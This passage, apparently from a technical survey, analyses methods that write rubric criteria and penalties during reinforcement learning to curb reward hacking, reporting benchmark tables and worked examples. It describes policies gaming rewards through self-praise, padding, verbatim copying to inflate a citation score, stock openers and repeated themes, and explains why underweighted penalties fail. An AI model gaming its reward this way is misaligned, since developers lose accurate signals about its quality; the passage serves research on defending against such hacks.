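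| Measure | Untrained | Static rubric | Criteria from single responses | Pairs with initial model | Pairs with previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts: rubric score | 55.4 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| General prompts: win rate | 39.0 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval: win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval: length-controlled | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
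| Arena-Hard: win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Expert problems: rubric score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Expert problems: win rate | 31.9 | 51.8 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond: accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K: accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare answers to open-ended requests. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. For the win rates on the general and expert prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each response with one from the initial model, in both orders. A response won only if Gemini preferred it in both orders, which is why the initial model scores below 50% against itself.

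Both variants beat the static rubric on every measure. The advertised gain of up to 8% matches the AlpacaEval result, where the variant using the previous policy gained 8.6 points. On questions with a checkable answer, gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points. The choice of control policy usually made little difference. The previous policy led on seven of the nine measures, by at most one point, but the initial model led by 4.5 points on the expert win rate.

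Another baseline added the same general requirements to every human-written rubric. This improved some measures but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 44.4%, so criteria written for each prompt seem to work better than a fixed list.

The rubric scores are the weakest evidence in the table because GPT-4.1-mini both awarded them and supplied the training reward. The evaluation rubrics were written by humans, though, and contained no elicited criteria. The win rates come from a different model that was given no rubric, but its instructions list depth and level of detail as merits. One of Ryu and colleagues' models did far better under these instructions than under Mahmoud and colleagues' stricter ones.

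An outside replication gave less favourable results. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to *EvoRubric*, used OnlineRubrics as a baseline when training two models on HealthBench. With Qwen3-4B, OnlineRubrics reached 8.0% of the attainable points on the hard cases, compared with 27.8% for static physician-written rubrics and 23.8% before reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, it was almost level with the static rubrics, at 37.7% against 38.3%. Training with OnlineRubrics took 26% longer.

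Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once and were testing a competitor to their own method. They also changed the set-up by letting new criteria accumulate in a pool and sampling only four responses per prompt. The smaller model's collapse may therefore be due more to the growing pool than to the original procedure, but it does show that adding criteria can do harm.

### No count of any hack

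Rezaei and colleagues motivate OnlineRubrics with examples of reward hacking, such as self-praise and needless detail in responses, but they don't measure how often these or any other named hacks occur with and without the new criteria. The benchmark gains could come from fewer hacks, but they could equally come from a more complete rubric that teaches the policy other things.

*OPD Before RL* compares two ways of preparing a policy for rubric training. At step 600, its keyword search flagged claims of correctness or rubric compliance in 75.2% of responses from one policy and 1.7% from the other. Regrading lowered the first policy's score from 0.830 to 0.404 and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. A similar count of self-praise under static and online rubrics, which OnlineRubrics lacks, would have tested the central claim directly.

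To examine the criteria themselves, Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to compare the initial rubrics with those from the last pass, then grouped the changes into themes. Reproducibility and transparency formed the largest group, followed by practicality (8.3%), then holistic evaluation and resistance to gaming (7.7%). Other groups concerned organisation, causal reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. The extractor wrote criteria against gaming, as instructed, so their presence is not evidence that the policy had been gaming the rubric or that it stopped.

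The AlpacaEval results come closest to measuring reward hacking. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Static rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but lowered the length-controlled rate by 0.2 points, so the whole gain was associated with longer answers. OnlineRubrics raised the length-controlled rate by 2.2 to 3.3 points over the untrained model, which suggests some real improvement. But the ordinary rate rose by 24 to 25 points, so most of that gain was still associated with longer answers.

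The static rubrics in these experiments also did not produce the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found, since the rubric-free judge preferred the trained model. The study therefore could not show that new criteria reverse such a decline. In Ryu and colleagues' test, where the decline was severe, the method did little to reverse it.

### When a prohibition is worth too little

A correct new criterion can still carry too little weight to stop a hack. Suppose a rubric has 10 points and a hack earns 3 of them. A response with the hack scores 10/10 and an honest one scores 7/10. The extractor detects the hack and adds a criterion worth 2 points that forbids it. The hacking response still scores higher, with 10/12 against 9/12 for the honest one.

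The hack's lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.08, but GRPO may cancel that reduction. If the responses differ only in whether they hack, dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages. In a group split evenly between hacks and honest responses, each hack gets +1 and each honest response gets −1, both before and after the change. A prohibition worth 3 points would produce a tie, and only one worth more would make the update discourage the hack.

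The new criterion does help when the responses also differ in other ways. Take four responses, two with the hack and two without, and let one of each kind miss a separate content criterion worth 4 points:

| Response | Points before (of 10) | Advantage before | Points after (of 12) | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, content complete | 10 | +1.40 | 10 | +1.21 |
| Hack, content missing | 6 | −0.20 | 6 | −0.73 |
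| Honest, content complete | 7 | +0.20 | 9 | +0.73 |
| Honest, content missing | 3 | −1.40 | 5 | −1.21 |

The average advantage of the two hacking responses falls from 0.60 to 0.24. Training promotes the hack more slowly but still promotes it.

OnlineRubrics has no step that matches a prohibition's weight to the points gained from the hack. The extractor weights each new criterion by its importance relative to the existing ones. It receives the rubric but not the judge's verdicts, so it has no record of how many points the hack has earned. If several pairs reveal the same fault, the deduplicating model may combine their weights, but the only guidance in its instructions is to do so "appropriately".

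The sample criteria for the glyoxal question are one example of this balance. The human-written rubric contained six negative criteria, worth 35 points in total, for errors such as impossible molecular structures. Among the criteria added through comparison with the initial model, five, worth 13 points in total, ask for further content: reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up. Another criterion, worth 3 points, asks for a concise response. A policy that earns the 13 points by writing more still gains 10 points overall if it loses the 3 for concision.

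In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric's total fixed instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts, with eight responses per prompt. When all eight earn full marks on a criterion, it no longer affects the advantages, and a language model may replace it with one that has the same maximum. Replacements that gave full marks for the absence of an observed flaw raised script quality by 3.82 points over a static rubric, compared with 1.98 points for replacements that rewarded a desired quality.

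Both kinds of criteria had positive weights, so the difference came from what they described. Criteria about flaws were more useful for training partly because 78.2% of those revisions restored differences in score between responses, compared with 67.5% for criteria about desired qualities.

In the 10-point example, replacing a fully met 3-point criterion with the prohibition would bring both responses to 7 points. Replacing a 4-point one would put the honest response ahead, 7 to 6. But the new criterion inherits its weight from the one it replaces, so whether it outweighs the points gained by the hack is a matter of luck. Tian and colleagues measured script quality, not how often any named hack occurred.

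### Hacks that both responses share

A comparison can only reveal a hack on which the two responses differ. How often they do depends on the control policy and on how far the hack has spread. Suppose that a certain share of the current policy's responses contain it, that the previous policy has the same share, and that the initial model never hacks. If the responses are independent, the chance that at least one of eight pairs shows a difference is:

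| Share of responses with the hack | Pairs with previous policy | Pairs with initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 34% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 15% | over 99.9% |

While the hack is rare, the previous policy is the better control, because either response in the pair can contain the hack. Once almost every response contains it, only the initial model still provides a contrast. Using the previous policy as the control gave slightly better benchmark results, but these don't show which control exposes hacks better.

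Comparing responses with the initial model's does not expose habits that the initial model already had, such as reflexive disclaimers or flattery. The extractor lists only differences, so it misses a fault that both responses contain. A rare hack may also be absent from all eight pairs. *RubricArmor* raises the broader objection that dynamic rubrics adapt only to behaviour that the policy has already produced.

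Even when two responses visibly differ, the extractor can mistake a polished hack for a property that makes one of them better. If it takes a confident claim of completeness as a sign of thoroughness, for example, the new criterion will reward the hack. OnlineRubrics at least doesn't assume in advance which response is better. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric-writing model partly on pairs in which the policy's later response counts as the better one, on the reasoning that policies improve during training. If the policy has begun to hack between the two responses, the rubric-writing model is rewarded for criteria that favour the hack.

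Even a criterion that correctly prohibits a hack can be added too late. Comparison with the initial model can expose a hack that appears in all of the current policy's responses to a prompt. But those responses all fail the new criterion equally, so it has no effect until the policy produces at least one response without the hack.

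## Negative rubrics in a deep-research agent: DR Tulu

In November 2025, a month after OnlineRubrics appeared, Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions released DR Tulu-8B. This eight-billion-parameter model is a deep-research agent, meaning that it searches the web and scientific papers, reads what it finds and writes a long answer with citations. They trained it with a dynamic rubric that includes explicit penalties, whereas every new criterion in OnlineRubrics had a positive weight. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*.

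### Persistent and evolving criteria

Each question's rubric has two parts. Before training, a program runs a search on the question and gives the top ten results to a language model, which uses them to write persistent criteria that apply throughout training. Its instructions mention only what a good answer must contain, so the persistent criteria probably have the same bias towards presence that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics.

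The other part consists of evolving criteria. Whenever a question comes up in training, the following happens:

1. The policy researches and answers it eight times.
2. A rubric writer, GPT-4.1, reads all eight rollouts and the existing rubric. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the rubric already covers everything that matters.
3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each final answer against the persistent criteria, the evolving ones kept from earlier and the new ones.
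4. GRPO updates the policy. The reward also includes small amounts for correct format, for searching and for citations.
5. A program discards some of the evolving criteria.

A positive criterion rewards a useful feature of a response that the rubric doesn't yet cover. A negative criterion, which Shao and colleagues call a negative rubric, penalizes a fault. The rubric writer's instructions reserve negative criteria for clear mistakes, not missing strengths. They also forbid pairs of criteria that make the same point, such as one that rewards clear explanations and another that penalizes their absence. The rubric writer gives each criterion a title and a description but no weight, so it cannot match a penalty to the reward gained from a hack.

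### Information that the policy lacks

The rubric writer does not have to be a better researcher than the policy, because it has more to read:

| | Policy, writing one response | Rubric writer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Its own | Those of all eight rollouts | None |
| Other responses to the question | No | Yes | No |
| Criteria | None | The whole rubric | One at a time |

If one rollout finds a decisive study that the other seven miss, the writer can turn it into a criterion. Shao and colleagues describe this as giving the verifier privileged information instead of more time to reason. They see it as their advantage over Rezaei and colleagues, whose extractor had no search results and so could not bring in outside knowledge.

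To check whether the extra information reaches the criteria, the DR Tulu paper counts how many are assertive, meaning that they state a fact the answer should contain rather than just name a topic. Of the criteria that a language model wrote without searching, 22% were assertive, compared with 56% of the persistent criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. A search-enabled model rated the factual accuracy of the assertive criteria at 0.94 for the group written without searching, 0.97 for the persistent group and 1.00 for the evolving group. The perfect score is a little generous, because the model was told not to deduct anything for claims it could neither confirm nor refute.

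This comparison concerns facts, which mostly belong in positive criteria. The other seven responses are the more useful part of the privileged information for writing prohibitions, because they show which habits are spreading.

### Ranking criteria by standard deviation

Without pruning, the evolving criteria would pile up, and the judge would have to apply each one to all eight responses. So the program calculates how much the scores on each criterion vary within the group:

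$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(g_{k,i}-\bar{g}_k\right)^2}$$

Here $g_{k,i}$ is the judge's score for response $i$ on criterion $k$, $\bar{g}_k$ is the average score on that criterion, and $G$ is the number of responses. The program removes every evolving criterion with a standard deviation of zero and keeps up to $K_{\max}$ of the rest, choosing those with the highest standard deviations. $K_{\max}$ was five per question. The program never removes persistent criteria.

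For a negative criterion that the judge marks only as met or not met, the standard deviation depends on how many of the eight responses have the fault:

| Responses with the fault | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Removed |
| 1 | 0.33 | Kept if among the top five |
| 2 | 0.43 | Kept if among the top five |
| 4 | 0.50 | Highest possible rank |
| 6 | 0.43 | Kept if among the top five |
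| 7 | 0.33 | Kept if among the top five |
| 8 | 0 | Removed |

The rule favours criteria for faults that about half the responses share. A criterion against a hack that has just appeared in one response ranks low, and it is dropped if five other criteria divide the responses more evenly. The rule treats the top and bottom rows identically, even though one describes a fault that has disappeared and the other a fault that has taken over.

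The program also stores each retained criterion under its own question, so it is reused only when that question comes up again. The final run made 14.5 passes through the data in 4,000 steps, so each question came up about once every 276 steps. By then the policy may have quite different habits. Any quick response to a new hack therefore has to come from the new criteria that the writer produces at each step for the questions in the batch.

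### Python code in a survey paper

Shao and colleagues demonstrate the effect of a negative criterion in a small experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, over and over on a single request to write a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (giving a language model retrieved documents to work from). One run kept a single criterion, that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. The other started with the same criterion and added evolving ones.

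Some rollouts contained Python code instead of a survey paper. In one, the policy seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire, since its script loads a file of survey responses and looks for similar ones. DR Tulu attributes the habit of writing code to Qwen models in general. In the second run, the rubric writer penalized the irrelevant code, and the number of responses with code fell during training compared with the run that kept only the initial criterion.

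The experiment shows that the writer can identify a fault nobody anticipated and that responses with that fault can then become rarer. But code was an easy fault to discourage. The initial criterion didn't reward it, so it wasn't a reward hack, and even a light penalty could be enough to discourage it. Only some of the responses contained code, so both the writer and GRPO had responses with and without it to compare. The evolving run may also have gained positive criteria about what a survey should cover, which would favour prose over code even without a negative criterion. A run with only the positive criteria would have separated the two effects.

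The paper and Shao and colleagues' announcement on Ai2's website name several other behaviours for negative criteria to suppress. These are closer to reward hacking, but neither source reports how often they occurred:

| Behaviour | What the policy could gain | Reported change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Python code in a survey paper | Nothing from the initial criterion | Decline relative to the static run |
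| Copying retrieved text word for word | Citation reward | None |
| Writing an overlong paragraph, then adding irrelevant statements with citations | Rubric points and citation reward | None |
| Padding an answer with irrelevant content | Apparent coverage | None |
| Overusing citations without real synthesis | Not specified | None |

The formula for the citation reward shows why copying is rewarded. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and checks whether each cited source supports the claim and is relevant to it. These two checks give each claim a score between 0 and 1. The reward is 0.6 times the average of these scores plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a real search result.

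Suppose an answer makes ten claims with an average score of 0.7, and all its citations are valid. Its citation reward is 0.82. If the policy appends ten sentences copied from its search results, each correctly cited, the copied sentences each score 1.0, which raises the average to 0.85 and the reward to 0.91. They don't have to be relevant to the question, because the check only covers whether each claim matches its source.

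A negative criterion against copying is hard for the judge to apply. The rubric writer can see the retrieved text and notice the copying, but the judge receives only the question, the final answer and the criterion. Unless the criterion quotes the copied passage, the judge has to guess from the style whether the answer was copied.

The policy may also have learned to copy before reinforcement learning began. Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 16,000 demonstrations, most of them written by GPT-5. In their published sample, an answer about AI in education, one cited sentence of 40 words is identical to a retrieved passage except that it omits an abbreviation and a closing range of dates. A single sample does not show how common this was. But if copying came from the demonstrations, it could be present in most rollouts from the first step, and comparisons within a group are least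 suited to exposing a habit that most of the rollouts share.

### Benchmark gains with several causes

DR Tulu's benchmark results are strong for its size, but they combine the effects of everything the team did:

| Stage | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| After fine-tuning on demonstrations | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
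| After 1,900 steps of reinforcement learning | 86.8 | 50.2 | 74.3 | 43.4 |
| After the longer run of 4,000 steps | 87.2 | 54.0 | 75.6 | 45.3 |

About two-thirds of the total improvement came from the demonstrations, before training used any rubrics. The later gains could have come from the persistent criteria, the positive or negative evolving criteria, the citation reward, or long practice with search tools.

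The largest gain from reinforcement learning was 14.5 points on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that averages four scores, two of which measure citations. By step 1,900, citation precision had risen by 23.3 points and citation recall by 22.1, while the scores for content and relevance had risen by 8.2 and 4.4. Citations therefore account for 78% of the gain. An agent could improve in this way either by citing honestly or by copying from its sources. Counting the word sequences that each answer shares with its search results would have taken little effort and could have distinguished the two.

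Shao and colleagues tested the role of the citation reward by continuing training from a checkpoint at step 650 to step 1,300, once with the reward and once without it. The average over the four benchmarks was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without. They conclude from this, and from a comparison with the evolving-rubric method switched on and off, that the method is the main source of the gains. The conclusion seems reasonable, but neither test removes the negative criteria while keeping the positive ones.

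The team also left the citation reward off from step 650 to step 3,350 of the main run, largely because it slowed training, and switched it back on when citation performance dropped. For two-thirds of the run, the policy therefore had no direct incentive to copy for the sake of citations. If copying declined during that time, the missing incentive might explain the decline just as well as any negative criterion.

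Another result suggests that evolving criteria did not fully prevent reward hacking. When the team started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, without demonstrations, the policy earned a higher training reward than the fine-tuned one and called its tools much more often, but outside evaluation revealed that it did far worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to score well with GPT-4.1-mini in particular, since the benchmarks used other judges. They also consider a mismatch between the training and benchmark rubrics as a possible cause.

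### When every response incurs the penalty

DR Tulu is more exposed than OnlineRubrics to the problem described at the end of the last section, where all responses to a prompt fail a prohibition equally. This is because DR Tulu's rubric writer compares the current policy's responses only with one another and not with the initial model's.

Take four responses that would each score 0.8, and a negative criterion that subtracts 0.5 for a certain hack. If all four contain the hack, each scores 0.3. The mean is 0.3 as well, so every advantage is zero. If one response is clean, it keeps its 0.8 and the mean rises to 0.425:

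| Group | Rewards | Reward minus mean: best response | Reward minus mean: others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contain the hack | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| One is clean | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| One contains it only partly | 0.55, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | +0.1875 | −0.0625 |

The third row is possible because DR Tulu's judge can give half marks, which here halves the penalty. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the values in both the second and third rows become +1.73 and −0.58. A response that still contains some of the hack, but less than the others, can therefore provide the same signal as a clean one, as long as the judge detects the difference.

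In the first row, a larger penalty doesn't break the tie, because all four responses would lose the same 5 points. A veto would also leave them tied, at zero.

Real responses usually differ in other ways too, so training does not stop. If two hacking responses would have scored 0.9 and 0.7, a penalty of 0.5 lowers them to 0.4 and 0.2, and the gap stays the same. GRPO still reinforces the better answer, including its hack. Someone who looked only at the rubric would see that the hack is prohibited, but not that the penalty has no effect on the update.

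The published algorithm does drop such a criterion, and an earlier step makes it unlikely to be written at all. The rubric writer's instructions include four differently worded versions of the requirement that each criterion distinguish between the responses or not apply equally to all of them. A writer that follows them will not include a criterion for a hack that all eight responses share. This fits poorly with Shao and colleagues' description of negative criteria as summaries of common undesirable behaviours.

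If the writer names the hack anyway, the new criterion counts towards that step's rewards, because pruning comes afterwards. But it lowers all eight scores by the same amount, so it cancels out. The program then deletes the criterion because its standard deviation is zero, and the writer has to find the hack again when the question returns some 276 steps later.

Pruning is a sensible way to save money, since a criterion on which all responses score alike contributes nothing to the current update. But if the policy later produces a clean response to that question, the criterion that would have rewarded it is gone. The program also deletes a penalty that has worked, because all responses score alike on it once none contains the hack. If the hack returns, nothing penalizes it until the writer detects it again.

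How much this matters depends on how close the hack is to universal. If the responses are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one clean response is:

| Share of responses with the hack | Chance of at least one clean response in eight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

Each step of DR Tulu's training covered 32 questions. If 99% of responses contained the hack, two or three of those questions would still have a clean response on average. Each clean response would receive a large advantage (+2.65) if the responses in its group differed in nothing else. Training can therefore still reverse a nearly universal hack if the rubric writer notices the difference in those few groups and does not mistake the clean response for the defective one.

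### Bringing back a contrast

It might seem that the group average is to blame and that another baseline would restore the signal. If the program compared the four hacking responses with a fixed value of 0.8, each would have an advantage of −0.5. But when every possible response receives the same advantage $c$, the updates cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

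The probabilities of all responses $y$ sum to 1, so the policy cannot make all of them less likely. A different baseline would add noise without giving the policy a direction to move in. The penalty works only if at least one response is better than the others in this respect.

The least intrusive change is to keep the criterion. A program could retain a penalty for as long as responses trigger it, or a developer who has found the hack could add the prohibition to the persistent criteria, which the program never removes. The penalty would then be in place whenever a clean response appeared. Sampling more responses would make a clean one more likely. If 99% of responses contain the hack, a group of 32 has a 28% chance of including a clean one, but it requires four times as many rollouts.

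If clean responses are too rare even for that, developers can sample them from the initial model, if it never had the hack, or from a checkpoint saved before the hack appeared. The current policy may also still write a clean answer when its instructions forbid the hack. Developers could fine-tune the policy on such answers. They could also use the method of *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, in which the policy learns from the token probabilities it produces when shown the rubric. This method doesn't need the responses in a group to differ. DR Tulu's training does penalize drift from the reference model, which has a similar effect, but the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and it restrains useful changes as much as hacks.

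Most of these remedies require someone to have already identified the hack, and going back to an earlier checkpoint also requires knowing roughly when it began. A rubric writer that compares only current responses can't easily identify the hack or tell when it began once all of those responses contain it.

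## Penalties written during training: Dynalize in counselling and story writing

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that keeps a single list of penalties for all prompts. A penalty stays on the list even when every response triggers it. DR Tulu's program, by contrast, stores each evolving criterion under one question and deletes it once all eight responses score alike on it. Most of the Dynalize team works at Sword Health, a digital health company, and they tested the method on counselling conversations and short stories.

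### A learned score with deductions

Dynalize does not start from a rubric. Its main reward comes from a preference reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. The network gives each response a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how likely people are to prefer the first response, $y^+$, to the second, $y^-$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{RM}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{RM}}(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

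Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point means 73%. Baldo and colleagues argue that such a model can capture qualities that are hard to write down as criteria. The drawback is that nobody can read off which features it rewards, so Dynalize subtracts penalties for the bad ones as they come to light:

$$r_t = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\, n_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the training reward at step $t$, $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for the response, and $n_t$ is the number of active penalties that the judge finds apply to the response. Baldo and colleagues call the list of active penalties the penalty buffer. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in all experiments.

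A lead of 0.5 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%. A hack that gains more than that still pays after one penalty, which is the same difficulty as with the underweighted prohibitions in OnlineRubrics. But Baldo and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a deduction that is too small at least weakens the update. Suppose that four replies to the same patient receive these scores, and only reply A contains a hack:

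| Reply | Reward-model score | Advantage | With one penalty on A | With two penalties on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | +0.40 | +0.03 | −0.35 |
| B | 1.1 | +0.10 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.15 |

Five of the 20 penalties that emerged in the counselling run concern the same habit, giving explanations that the patient did not ask for, such as how an exercise acts on the nervous system. One long explanation could trigger several of them, at 0.5 points each. This overlap can accidentally make up for a weight that is too low, but it also means that a useful explanation loses more points when it is wrongly penalized.

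### How a penalty enters and leaves the buffer

The procedure runs alongside training:

1. At each step, the policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. Every five steps, a program draws 32 of the previous step's 512 rollouts, two from each of 16 groups. It labels each one by whether its reward-model score is above or below the group's average.
3. A large model called the proposer, GLM 5.2, reads the 32 rollouts, their scores and the active penalties. It describes faults that it finds in the higher-scored responses, or returns an empty list.
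4. A program keeps a candidate only if the proposer cites evidence from at least two groups. A second model call rejects candidates that an active penalty already covers. At most one new penalty enters the buffer per round.
5. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new rollout against all active penalties in a single pass.

The labels direct the proposer to the responses that training is about to reinforce. A fault that occurs only in low-scored responses needs no penalty, because the reward model already discourages it. The proposer works in the background while training continues with the existing list, so the team could use a large model for this job.

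Dynalize removes a penalty from its buffer when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it. Unlike DR Tulu's pruning, this rule keeps a penalty against a hack that has spread to every response. The deduction still cancels out within a group when every response receives it, but because the penalty stays in the buffer, the first response without the hack, on any prompt, will avoid the deduction that the rest of its group receives.

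The rule discards a penalty once it has worked. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length entered the buffer at step 25 and later dropped out, and the proposer had to write a new version at step 45. How easily this happens depends on how many rollouts are checked. A hack that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 72% chance of not appearing in a sample of 32, but only a 0.6% chance of not appearing in a full batch of 512.

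### Better answers at a lower reward

For counselling, the team used 10,000 samples from private, anonymised conversations. The policy wrote the counsellor's next reply, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. For stories, the team used 12,414 prompts and an existing reward model from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which had collected human preferences between stories on Reddit. Reward models of this type agreed with the human choice in 78% of held-out pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model used as a judge.

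Baldo and colleagues trained the policy for 200 steps in each domain, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. They tracked quality with two outside benchmarks. Their sign of hacking was a benchmark score that fell while the reward-model score rose.

| Run | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
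| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Counselling is scored on MindEval, from 1 to 6, and stories on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, from 0 to 100. Dynalize's average over the last 50 steps exceeds even the best checkpoint of the run without penalties, by 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in stories, so stopping that run early would not have matched Dynalize. By step 200, Dynalize's scores had fallen 0.12 and 1.6 points from their peaks, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 without penalties. Some of Dynalize's drop is bound to be chance, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, but hacks that the proposer missed would produce the same kind of drop.

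The last column gives an idea of how wrong the story reward model was. A lead of 1.26 points means the model predicts that people would prefer a typical story from the run without penalties about 78% of the time, but the benchmark ranks the run with penalties higher. In counselling, the lead is only 0.08 points, which corresponds to 52%. The penalties there removed a good deal of bad behaviour while barely lowering the reward.

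In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a patient, and a judge then rates the whole conversation on five aspects. The paper checks these ratings against those of four psychologists. When two of the psychologists compared a pair of models talking to the same simulated patient, they agreed on the better one in 53–76% of cases. The judge agreed with individual psychologists in 56–77% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other.

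That validation does not directly apply here. Pombal and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, while Baldo and colleagues saved money by using GLM 5.2 as both patient and judge, with shorter conversations. GLM 5.2 was also the proposer, so it helped define the faults and then graded the result. As a check, the team had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points in their ratings, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. Only GLM 5.2 judged the stories, so those results have no such check.

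About half the counselling gain comes from one of the five aspects, AI-specific communication quality, which rose by 1.14 points. This aspect covers natural wording, repeated phrases and formulaic structure. The proposer's instructions list formulaic openers and closers among the faults to look for. The other four aspects, including clinical competence and professional conduct, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points. Every rating came from a language model, and the team trained each version only once. But without penalties, scores peaked early and then declined in both domains and in two further counselling experiments.

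### Habits that take over

One published conversation illustrates what the ratings measure. A person under stress says praying is all they can do. The policy trained on the reward model alone replies "Okay, I hear you", lists the person's troubles, and asks whether they want to talk about something else or keep going. The Dynalize policy says it is glad they have prayer and asks what they pray for when they think of their grandfather.

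A single "Okay" at the start of a reply does no harm, but when training used only the reward model, the share of replies to unseen conversations that began this way grew from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered such openings took effect. The only counselling penalty that mentions "Okay" entered the buffer at step 47, and it describes casual filler before a question. The judge kept finding filler at a low rate until the end of training. Another published Dynalize reply opens with "Got it.", which serves much the same purpose as "Okay".

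The story policy trained without penalties settled on one theme whatever the prompt, and by the end almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". This kind of hack is hard for Dynalize to penalize, because the fault is repetition across stories and the judge is given one response at a time. The proposer's instructions therefore require penalties that a judge can apply to a single response. A galactic empire doesn't make a story bad, so the proposer has to find a fault within the individual story. The closest penalty, from step 40, is for raising the stakes to cosmic or planetary extremes that the prompt does not suggest, which would not cover a story that mentions the galaxy in passing.

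Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, which the reward model never scores. Without penalties, the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues point out that the policy writes its answer with the reasoning in context, so a pattern rewarded in the answer may carry over to the reasoning. The usual update also encourages this, because it applies a rollout's advantage to the reasoning as well as the story.

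Naming the forum might even help the policy write stories that Reddit readers favour, which would score well because the reward model was trained on those readers' preferences. The experiment does not show whether the phrase has this effect or merely accompanies high-scoring stories. Either way, developers who read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing would increasingly find the same stock phrase, and a detector that checks only final answers would miss the change.

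OpenAI has described a similar spread in its commercial models, which developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company traced this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Its audit, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, found that in 76.2% of datasets this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit also appeared outside it.

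To measure how common the counselling hacks were, Baldo and colleagues had the judge check the final policies against all 20 penalties. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties triggered at least one, and the average was more than four per reply. The Dynalize policy averaged fewer than two. The comparison somewhat favours Dynalize, because its policy had trained against the same judge and the same list. The count would also exclude any hack that the Dynalize policy learned but the proposer never described.

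### Longer conversations and a better reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether changes elsewhere in training would make penalties unnecessary. One change was to train on longer conversations, in which a language model played the patient and the policy wrote up to four replies per rollout. The reward was the average of the reward model's scores for these replies. Because the policy continues from its own earlier replies, the reward model's input shows when the policy has already said "Okay" three times, and this may lower the score.

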